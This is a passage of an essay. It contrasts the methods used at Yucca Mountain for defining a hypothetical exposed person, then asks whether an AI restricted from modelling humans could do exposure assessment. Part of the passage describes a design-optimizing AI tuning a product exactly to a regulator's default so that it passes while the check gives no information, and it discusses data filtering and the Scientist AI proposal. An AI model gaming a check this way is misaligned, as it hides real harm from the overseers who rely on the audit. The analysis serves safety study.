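The committee agreed that the standard should protect a critical group, the small set of people at highest risk, but disagreed about how to imagine that group 100,000 years from now. A substantial majority favored the statistical method in the report's Appendix C. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, favored the simpler method in Appendix D and explained why in his dissent, *Personal Supplementary Statement* (1995).

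The majority's "probabilistic critical group" would come out of a long simulation:

1. Choose a kind of community, such as the farmers who now live in Amargosa Valley, south of the mountain.
2. Survey their wells, water use and food, and find out how farming depends on soil and the depth of the groundwater.
3. Simulate the plume many times, since nobody knows exactly where it will go.
4. For each plume, find the time when the contamination under farmable land is worst.
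5. Scatter imaginary farms over the area in line with the surveys, many times over, and calculate everyone's dose.
6. Divide the area into small zones. Keep the zone with the highest average risk and any others with at least a tenth of that risk.
7. Average the risk in those zones, then average over all the plumes.

Step 6 picks new zones for each plume, so the group moves with the contamination. The committee didn't want to give applicants a reason not to study the site, as a fixed village could. If the plume could take any of ten equally likely paths and only one passed under the village, the calculated risk would be a tenth of what it would be if geologists knew the plume was heading there.

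Appendix D starts with a farmer who draws water from the most contaminated part of the aquifer, drinks nothing else and grows all of the household's food with it. The farmer represents the top of the critical group. Risks within such a group may differ by up to a factor of ten, so if they are spread evenly, the average is a little over half of the farmer's risk. The assessor compares that average with the limit. (The main text of the report says a third, which fits a different assumption about the spread.)

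The farmer scenario would normally give the higher dose. As an invented example, suppose the farmer would receive 0.3 millisieverts a year. Under Appendix D, the group's average is then about 0.16. Under Appendix C, if surveys show that people get a third of their food and water from local wells, and half of the simulated wells in the worst zones miss the plume, the average is 0.05. The committee did not calculate doses for Yucca Mountain by either method, but Pigford also expected the majority's method to give much lower doses.

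He preferred the farmer for several reasons. He thought it unreasonable to assume that no family would live like the farmer over thousands of generations. If the farmer was safe, so was everyone else with an ordinary diet and ordinary sensitivity to radiation. Repository projects in Britain, Sweden, Finland, Canada and Switzerland made similar assumptions, and the committee could not name a project that had used the majority's method.

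Pigford also thought that the statistics gave a false impression of knowledge. Nobody then lived within 20 miles of the mountain, because that land was publicly owned. An assessor who projected today's settlements into the future would in effect assume a permanent 20-mile exclusion zone. The result would also depend on where the assessor drew the zones. Suppose ten people in a zone would each receive 0.3 millisieverts. If the assessor extends the zone to include 90 others who would receive 0.01 each, the average falls from 0.3 to 0.039, and the repository looks nearly eight times safer. Appendix C concedes that an analyst might manipulate the calculation and suggests that guidelines written during the rulemaking could limit this.

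The majority worried mainly that the farmer might be an extreme case. It wanted to protect nearly everyone without letting a few people with unusual habits decide whether the country could have a repository. It also liked that its method accounted for where the land could support farming and started with facts about real people.

Both sides cited the same ICRP advice to make "cautious, but reasonable" assumptions, but they disagreed about what British experts had meant by "unusual habits". Pigford thought the phrase referred to people like the few near the Sizewell reactor site who lived almost entirely on local clams. A British inquiry had left those people out of its critical group. He pointed out that the same experts recommended using a few families of subsistence farmers as the critical group for waste disposal.

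Fri replied in a short appendix that Pigford was making a policy argument, which science could not settle. He was right, but the same was true of the majority's preference. In his best argument, also about policy, Pigford wrote that if using the farmer made the standard too strict, it would be far better to relax the dose limit than to adopt a calculation that was so hard to defend. A change in the limit is much easier for people to notice than a change in how a simulation distributes hypothetical farms.

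His claim that everyone else is safe if the farmer is safe holds only if the farmer's own dose meets the limit. Appendix D applies the limit to the group's average dose, as critical-group methods do, so the farmer could receive nearly twice the limit from a repository that just passes.

### The person in the rule

In *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), EPA chose a single hypothetical person, the "reasonably maximally exposed individual", rather than either group. It rejected the subsistence farmer because it could find nobody living that way at the mountain or in the direction the groundwater flows. It considered the probabilistic group too speculative, and feared that people who received little or no radiation would lower the average. EPA defined its hypothetical person by combining a few high values with average ones, as in Superfund's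 reasonable maximum exposure.

| | Probabilistic critical group | Subsistence farmer | Reasonably maximally exposed individual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | Wherever simulated farms meet the simulated plume | Above the most contaminated groundwater | Above the most contaminated groundwater outside the controlled area around the repository |
| Food | Range found in surveys | All grown with contaminated water | Average diet in Amargosa Valley today |
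| Drinking water | Range found in surveys | All from the contaminated well | 2 liters a day from local wells |
| What the assessor compares with the limit | Average of the group | A half or a third of the farmer's risk | This person's own dose |

The current *Individual-Protection Standard* (in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations) requires the Department of Energy to survey the residents of Amargosa Valley and use the mean values for their diet and way of life to define a hypothetical person. This person may receive at most 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years, and 1 millisievert a year after that for as long as the geology stays stable. EPA estimates that these doses carry annual risks of fatal cancer of about 8.5 in a million and 60 in a million.

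The survey affects the result more than the default of 2 liters of drinking water a day does, because EPA expected most of the dose to come from food grown with contaminated water. EPA calls the 2 liters a high value, since people also drink beverages made elsewhere, but for food the rule uses an average from the survey. Suppose a subsistence farmer would receive 10 units of radiation from drinking water and 90 from food. Someone who drinks the same water but gets only a third of their food locally would receive 10 + 30 = 40. If the survey shows that people get half of their food locally, the figure rises to 55.

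By the same numbers, EPA's choice was not clearly more lenient than Pigford's. Appendix D would compare about 50 of the farmer's 100 units with the limit, and the report's main text would compare about 33. The figure of 40 lies between the two.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides on the license, also made an assumption about water use. In its *Required characteristics of the reasonably maximally exposed individual*, the well water has the average concentration of radionuclides for a community that uses 3,000 acre-feet a year, or about 3.7 billion liters. If the groundwater delivers 3.7 billion becquerels a year to the community's wells, each liter contains 1 becquerel. If the community used a tenth as much water and its wells still captured all of the contamination, each liter would contain 10. So although this person lives above the most contaminated part of the plume, the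 concentration in the water depends partly on how much the neighbors are assumed to pump.

The choice of location also relied on a prediction. EPA placed the person about 18 kilometers south of the repository, although groundwater closer in could be more contaminated. It reasoned that nearer the mountain the water is so deep that people could afford to pump enough to drink but not enough to grow food. At 18 kilometers they could do both, and would receive a higher dose. One commenter objected that nobody can predict economic conditions so far ahead. The objection has some force, since the committee itself had cited advances in pumping as a change that few people foresaw. EPA was following the committee's advice to assume present technology, which limits speculation, although the assumption may still be wrong.

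EPA had first proposed placing the person at a highway junction about 2 kilometers farther south. Although the rule was meant to last a million years, EPA moved the person closer to the repository after learning that the county planned to develop the land in between over the next 20 years.

Paiute and Shoshone representatives told EPA that their people gather plants and use springs in the area, and asked it to consider this. EPA replied that the springs are mostly farther away and draw on a deeper aquifer that the plume is unlikely to reach. It added that wild plants would take up less contamination than irrigated crops, and that tribal members visit the area only occasionally, whereas the rule's hypothetical resident lives there. This is a reasonable argument that the tribes would receive lower doses than that resident. It relies mainly on hydrology, and EPA cited no survey of what tribal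 members gather or how much of it they eat.

EPA acknowledged that its approach was speculative, but considered it less speculative than assuming a way of life that nobody in the valley followed. The Academy called EPA's choice "broadly consistent" with its own recommendations.

### A single borehole

Congress had also asked whether scientists could predict the probability that people would accidentally break into the repository over 10,000 years. The committee concluded that they could not, and that nobody could count on institutions to guard the site for more than a few centuries. It recommended calculating the effects of one hypothetical intrusion and keeping the result separate from the main assessment because, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission summarized the advice, the probability of an intrusion would be highly speculative. The calculation would show how well the repository would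 hold up after a breach.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human intrusion scenario* requires the Department of Energy to assume that someone exploring for groundwater drills one hole straight through a degraded waste package and into the aquifer below, using methods common in the region today. Nobody seals the hole carefully, and natural processes slowly change it. Water enters the package, dissolves some of the waste and carries it down the hole to the groundwater. The Department then calculates the dose to the same hypothetical resident.

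Some of these assumptions are harsh, since a driller who picked a spot at random would probably miss the packages, and a careful one might plug the hole. Others make the result milder, because they allow only one hole, no solid waste falling into it, and no unlikely natural event that makes things worse. The scenario counts only the waste that water carries down to the aquifer, so it leaves out anything the drill brings to the surface and the dose to the drillers. Passing shows that a repository can withstand this particular accident, but nobody can say whether the scenario as a whole is cautious, because that would require knowing how often people will drill and what they will do with what they find.

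Even this scenario uses some evidence about human habits. EPA noted that Yucca Mountain has few known resources apart from groundwater, which makes a search for water a natural reason to drill. The land around the government's other deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, contains oil, gas and minerals, and EPA based the intrusion scenario there on past and present drilling for these resources.

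### What the fixed scenarios achieved

The scenarios made it possible to reach a decision. Engineers can estimate the dose a specified person would receive from a specified plume, even though nobody can calculate what dose people will receive in 100,000 years. The Department of Energy and its critics can therefore argue about corrosion and groundwater without having to agree on whether people will be growing food in Nevada then.

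Default scenarios also allow fairly good comparisons between designs. A thicker canister won't change what farmers eat, whereas a different filter did change how smokers smoked. If one design releases half as much of every radioactive element as another, people receive half the dose no matter how they live.

The comparison is less reliable when two designs release different elements. Suppose one design would give people a dose of 30 units through drinking water and 20 through food if they grew all their food, while another would give them 10 and 60. If they grow a quarter of their food, the total doses are 35 and 25, and the second design is better. If they grow all of it, the totals are 50 and 70, and the first is better. To choose between the designs, an assessor would need to know roughly how much of their food people grow.

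The government could not find out who would live near the mountain, so it decided whom to protect. The committee warned against reading the calculated doses as forecasts of exposure. The real dose from the mountain's wells will be zero if nobody lives nearby, but a family living off the land there could receive 100 units instead of the 40 calculated in the earlier example. According to Appendix D, any such scenario can ensure protection only for future people who eat as we do or whose diets would not give them a higher dose.

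The rule still relied on behavioral data. Future residents cannot be surveyed, so it used a survey of the people who live in Amargosa Valley now. Without any survey, the Department could still have assumed that all food was local, as Pigford wanted. In the example, the repository would then have to release 60 percent less to meet the limit.

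## Could an AI that does not model humans work from defaults?

The Yucca Mountain rule fully describes the person it protects, so a computer could calculate that person's dose without knowing anything else about people. A restricted AI, one deliberately built with no human models or as few as possible, might do the same for a polluted well or a tube of glue. Nobody appears to have tested such a system on this kind of task, so we can only infer an answer from how defaults work and from experiments that removed other kinds of knowledge from AI models.

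### How strict is the ban?

A literal ban on human models would rule out even EPA's default of 2.5 liters of water a day, because that figure is a prediction about how much people drink. *Thoughts on Human Models* is mainly concerned with modeling psychology and approval. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted low mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences, so that knowing one would reveal little about the other. By that measure a ban is a matter of degree, and developers could draw the line in at least three places.

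A loose ban on modeling humans excludes models of minds but allows statistics about behavior. The system could then run simulations like Dawoud and Purucker's to work out how cautious a default is, and for whom. It could also predict some behavior without using any psychology. Suppose surveys at two strengths of a cleaning product show that people use 50% more when the strength is halved. The system could fit a curve to those results and estimate use at a strength in between. The estimate would be about as good as the surveys, but the curve would not help with a product that has a feature nobody has surveyed.

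Under a defaults-only ban, the system can use only the values that regulators have published. It can still run the intake equation, and run it backward to get a screening level. But it can't determine how conservative a default is or whom it leaves out, because that depends on the distribution of behavior behind the default. Given a default of 6.5 grams of fish a day, it would calculate a limit for the Columbia River the same way as for any other river.

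A total ban on modeling humans excludes every number derived from people, including body weight, water intake, and any water-quality limit, since these limits assume how much fish people eat. The system can still model how a solvent moves through gravel or how fast a canister corrodes, and it can calculate the most that an object could release. It can also identify when one design is better for everyone because it releases less of every substance by every route. It can't determine whether either design is safe, or rank two designs when one puts more into drinking water and the other more into food.

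### Five jobs in an assessment

An exposure assessment involves choosing a scenario, setting its values, calculating the result, refining it if the case fails the screen, and revising it when habits change. The table shows who could do each job under each ban.

| Job | Loose ban | Defaults-only ban | Total ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the scenario | People | People, in advance | People |
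| Setting the values | AI reads them from surveys; people choose the percentile | People, in advance | People, who keep them from the AI |
| Calculating | AI | AI | AI as far as the concentration; people finish |
| Refining after a failed screen | AI identifies what to measure; people observe the users | AI can change the product or improve the physical data | The same, if people report the failure |
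| Revising when habits change | People repeat the survey; AI updates the result | People revise the default | People |

Calculation is the only step the AI can do alone, and under a total ban on modeling humans it can do only part of that step. People have to decide which percentile of the survey data to use as a default value, though anyone with the survey can then look it up.

Refining is also hard. A restricted AI could find from chemistry alone that the hobby glue would pass its screen with less solvent. A smaller tube might also work, but only if people don't open a second one. Someone would have to tell the AI which changes to the product are likely to change how people use it.

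The arithmetic does not show when a default is out of date. EPA took 23 years to make its first general revision, and a restricted AI would have used the old figures throughout. A physical measurement might give some warning. For example, if the amount of a cleaning chemical in a town's sewage doubled, the AI could report that something had changed, and people could then find out what.

### What an optimizer does to a default

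Assessors usually apply a default to an existing product design. If an AI instead uses the default as one of its constraints when searching for a design, the same default can protect fewer people.

Suppose people use a median of 5 grams of a cleaning product a day. Use is lognormal with a geometric standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of users are between 2.5 and 10 grams. The 95th percentile is 5 × 2<sup>1.645</sup>, or 15.6 grams, and the regulator makes this the default. An ingredient in the product is unsafe above 10 units a day. If each gram contains s units, the share of users over the limit is:

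$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln\left(10/(5s)\right)}{\ln 2}\right)$$

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

At 0.5 units per gram, a person would have to use 20 grams a day to reach the limit of 10 units. That is two standard deviations above the median, so about 2.3 percent of users get an unsafe dose. The calculated dose at the default is 7.8 units, which is well below the limit, so the product passes.

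Suppose that stronger cleaners clean better and an AI looks for the best one the rule allows. It will raise the strength to 0.64 units per gram, where the calculated dose is exactly 10 units. The 5 percent of users who use more than the default will then exceed the limit. Among a million users, the number over the limit rises from about 23,000 to 50,000, although both products comply with the rule. The AI can reach this result without knowing anything about people or having bad intentions.

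Human designers often stay well below a limit, and that margin protects people whom the default doesn't cover. A default's good record with human designers may therefore overstate how well it would protect people if an AI searched hard among the designs the limit allows.

The calculation also assumes that use stays the same when the product changes. Suppose the AI halves the cleaner's strength to 0.32. The calculated dose falls to 5 units, and the share of users over the limit appears to fall to 0.4 percent. But if people use twice as much because the cleaner is weaker, the share returns to 5 percent. Smokers did something similar with low-yield cigarettes.

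| Design | Units per gram | Calculated dose at the default | How use changes | Users over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 7.8 | No change | 2.3% |
| Tuned to the limit | 0.64 | 10 | No change | 5% |
| Half strength | 0.32 | 5 | No change | 0.4% |
| Half strength | 0.32 | 5 | Up by half | 2.0% |
| Half strength | 0.32 | 5 | Doubles | 5% |
| Tuned, in a bottle that pours faster | 0.64 | 10 | Up by half | 14% |

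The case in the last row can occur without any change in the chemistry. If the AI proposes several bottles and the company picks the one that sells best, and that bottle happens to pour faster, people will use more of the product while the calculated dose stays at the limit.

A loose ban would help with part of this. If the AI has the whole distribution, the regulator can tell it to leave no more than one user in 1,000 over the limit, and it will calculate that the strength must be below about 0.24. The default alone isn't enough to work this out, because a distribution with the same 95th percentile but a geometric standard deviation of 1.5 would allow a strength as high as 0.36. Even with today's distribution, the AI still wouldn't know how people will react to the weaker product.

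### Can developers remove knowledge of people?

All of this assumes that someone can build a restricted AI. One way would be to avoid human text altogether. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that a system trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human writing and video. The other way is to remove material from ordinary training data, which researchers have tried with other subjects.

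In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology related to weapons from training data, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject and dropped every training document that contained at least two of them, which removed about 8 percent of the documents from the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on the remaining documents.

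The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the removed material. They also resisted relearning that material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

A filter at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere. The researchers found it hard to define what to remove.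 When they added the classifier that did best on artificial test documents as a second step on real ones, the filter did slightly worse than no filter at all.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models while trying to preserve their knowledge of biology. They hid individual tokens instead of discarding whole documents, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the factor was only about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little of its knowledge of biology. Filtering worked better on larger models.

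None of these experiments targeted knowledge of human behavior, and newer work doesn't seem to have either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested removing text about AI and found that it added only marginal gains to training models on favorable examples. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), which is closer to the subject, reports that safety training suppresses what models say about minds, including their own. When the researchers disabled the effects of that training, the models attributed more than twice as much mind to themselves, but their scores on two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs hardly changed (–1.4 and +0.2 percentage points). A model's denial that it understands minds is therefore poor evidence that it can't predict them.

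Filtering may work poorly for knowledge about people. O'Brien and Casper's group suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. Exposure tables are precise and rare, but a system can learn what people want, fear and believe from almost any novel, email or product review. If this is right, a filter could easily remove data on how many liters people drink, but would leave most of what a system needs to manipulate them.

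The tests of unrelated ability support the same conclusion. One test in *Deep Ignorance* asks a model to pick the plausible continuation of an everyday situation, so the researchers treated some knowledge of human behavior as worth preserving. A developer of a restricted AI would want the score on that test to fall.

Even measuring such ignorance would be difficult. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer got 46 percent of the original multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so they used stricter versions of the test. The shortcut works because of how people write exam questions, so a system that discovers it has learned something about people.

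### Limiting goals instead of knowledge

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI becomes dangerous when it combines intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals of its own, and it would do little except estimate probabilities. It could know a great deal about people, because in their view a system can model agents without being one. They treat narrowing an AI's knowledge to a single field as a separate option, which might make some limited agents safe enough to use.

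*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a design with two parts, a generator that proposes explanations and a neutral estimator that estimates how probable they are. This would be useful for exposure assessment because the system could estimate how much glue people use and how uncertain that estimate is. The developers would also rewrite the training data to attribute claims to their sources. The claim that people eat 6.5 grams of fish a day would become a record that EPA once assumed they did. The system could then weigh that assumption against the tribes' own survey, which a system confined to published defaults could not do.

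The estimator would be trained without feedback on the effects of its predictions, so it could not learn to favor some outcomes. This matters for products because a prediction that a product is safe can encourage people to use more of it. Fornasiere and Richardson's group would handle such cases by asking the system what would happen if it gave one answer or another. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers is still an open problem.

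They also suggest that a public version might have to refuse questions about the behavior of agents, so that nobody could ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Taken literally, this rule would also block questions about how much glue people will use, so regulators would need a less restricted version.

The safety case for the Scientist AI is limited. Bengio (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offers guarantees against goals that arise within the predictor, but notes that somebody could still make the predictor part of an agent. LawZero, the organization developing the Scientist AI, adds that the argument rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Exposure assessors have most reason to fear an honest mistake about people's habits, so they would need to check the Scientist AI against surveys too.

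### Does withholding exposure tables make anyone safer?

Restricting an AI's knowledge sacrifices some usefulness for safety, so the case for withholding each piece depends on what it would enable. The seven numbers in EPA's current drinking-water calculation for a resident come to about 21 digits at three digits each, which is about as much data as a nine-letter word in a text file. A system could learn almost nothing from them about how to frighten, flatter or deceive someone.

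Proposals to prevent AI manipulation focus on material other than exposure data. Skladany's *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* calls for a legal ban on training AI on research in behavioral economics and neuroscience. Its examples include framing effects, loss aversion and herd behavior, none of which an assessor needs to calculate an intake. The proposal allows exceptions for medical and public health research, with a barrier between those systems and others. Skladany concedes that an AI might infer the same weaknesses from ordinary human communication.

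Behavioral data call for more caution the more detailed they are. A survey of a small group can identify its members, and a diary of when someone is at home could help a burglar or a blackmailer. Percentiles for a large population carry little of this risk.

Published defaults may pose a greater problem than the surveys behind them. Kumar and Garrabrant's leading worry was that a system might know too much about how people will judge its work. The 15.6 grams in the cleaning example is only a rough description of users, but it is the exact figure the regulator uses to check the product. If the AI tunes the product to that figure, the product is certain to pass and the check provides no new information. A rule that allows the AI to use only defaults therefore gives it the number that makes the audit less independent, while withholding the distribution that would show how many people are at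 risk.

A loose ban still has disadvantages. It is harder to enforce than a ban on all data about people, because inspectors must judge which statistics are harmless, and a large enough collection of statistics might reveal more than any one table. But withholding ordinary intake rates seems to add very little safety, and in the cleaning example it could put thousands of people over the limit.

### Choosing a scenario without knowing what people want

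Giving the AI default numbers would not be enough if it also had to choose the scenario, because that seems to require some understanding of motives. An assessor who doesn't know what people find valuable, pretty or annoying will have trouble guessing that they might share out glowing cesium or leave a safety cap off.

A restricted AI could start from the physical side and list every way a substance might reach a body, by mouth, lungs or skin, in every place the product might go. It would have no reason to assume that a steel capsule stays shut, so it might list swallowed cesium chloride where an expert would leave it out. That could be an advantage, because experts share habits of thought about what is worth considering.

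But the list of physically possible uses would be very long and in no useful order. Washing hands with dishwashing liquid and using wall paint as body paint are both physically possible, and it takes some familiarity with people to tell which one to plan for.

Assuming the worst in every case would not solve this. If an assessor assumed that someone might swallow even a thousandth of the cesium in a radiotherapy machine like the one in Goiânia, no such machine would be approved, and hospitals could not use them to treat patients. To approve anything useful, somebody has to judge that certain acts are too unlikely to count, or that locks and inspections will prevent them.

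People are not reliable at predicting behavior for exposure scenarios either. For the distant future, the Yucca Mountain committee left the choice of scenario to the regulator as a matter of policy. An AI's ignorance of human motives is no disadvantage there, because it shouldn't be making that public decision anyway. But familiarity with people does help in choosing a scenario for a cleaning product that will be sold next year, and the AI would have to get that help from someone else.

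### People supply the scenarios and measure the results

The natural remedy is to have people choose the scenario and its values, have the AI design the product, and then have people check the design against measured exposure. Some of the filtering results suggest that the AI could use the values it is given. When O'Brien and Casper's team gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models did well, even though they had never learned the subject. A restricted AI could probably use a table of intake rates in the same way, receiving it for one task without storing it permanently. The team suggested a similar arrangement for sensitive biology, in which a company gives only trusted users access to a database.

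The same result also means that the system may be able to use a file on its users' psychology if someone gives it one, so the people who supply the scenarios have to keep them narrow.

The AI would also need to recognize when a question is about people and hand it over. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones. When trained to decline medical questions, the version whose medical tokens they had replaced did so more reliably. Filtered models without that training often answered anyway, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A restricted AI that hadn't learned to decline might likewise invent a figure for how much glue people use.

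Measurement is the more important half of the remedy because it doesn't depend on the default that the AI tuned its design to. For the cleaning product, the company could give volunteers a harmless version that looks and works the same, and weigh the bottles before and after a month. Multiplying the amount used by the planned strength gives each person's dose. If 5 percent of users would be over the limit, the company needs 59 volunteers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. With 200 volunteers, it could expect about 10 over the limit for the tuned product and about 29 for the one that pours faster, a difference that would be hard to miss. To check a target of one user in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 volunteers.

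These checks are much slower than an AI that can propose hundreds of designs a day. The tribes of the Columbia River needed three weeks just to interview their members. If each design took that long to test, a company could test about 17 a year. It would be tempted to test only the first version and assume that people use later ones the same way, which is the mistake regulators made with cigarettes.

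The AI also learns something about people from test results. If it sees only whether each design passed, it can use ten results to narrow the highest safe strength to about a thousandth of the original range. This is fairly harmless, since the AI learns little beyond how much cleaner people use. If the company instead asks a panel which designs look safe, the AI learns what persuades the panel. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that some existing safety methods might work without human models if an independent, purely algorithmic system replaced the human feedback. Weighing bottles comes close to this, but people still have to pour from them.

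For a waste repository, people can write the scenario and an AI can calculate the dose, but this last check is impossible.
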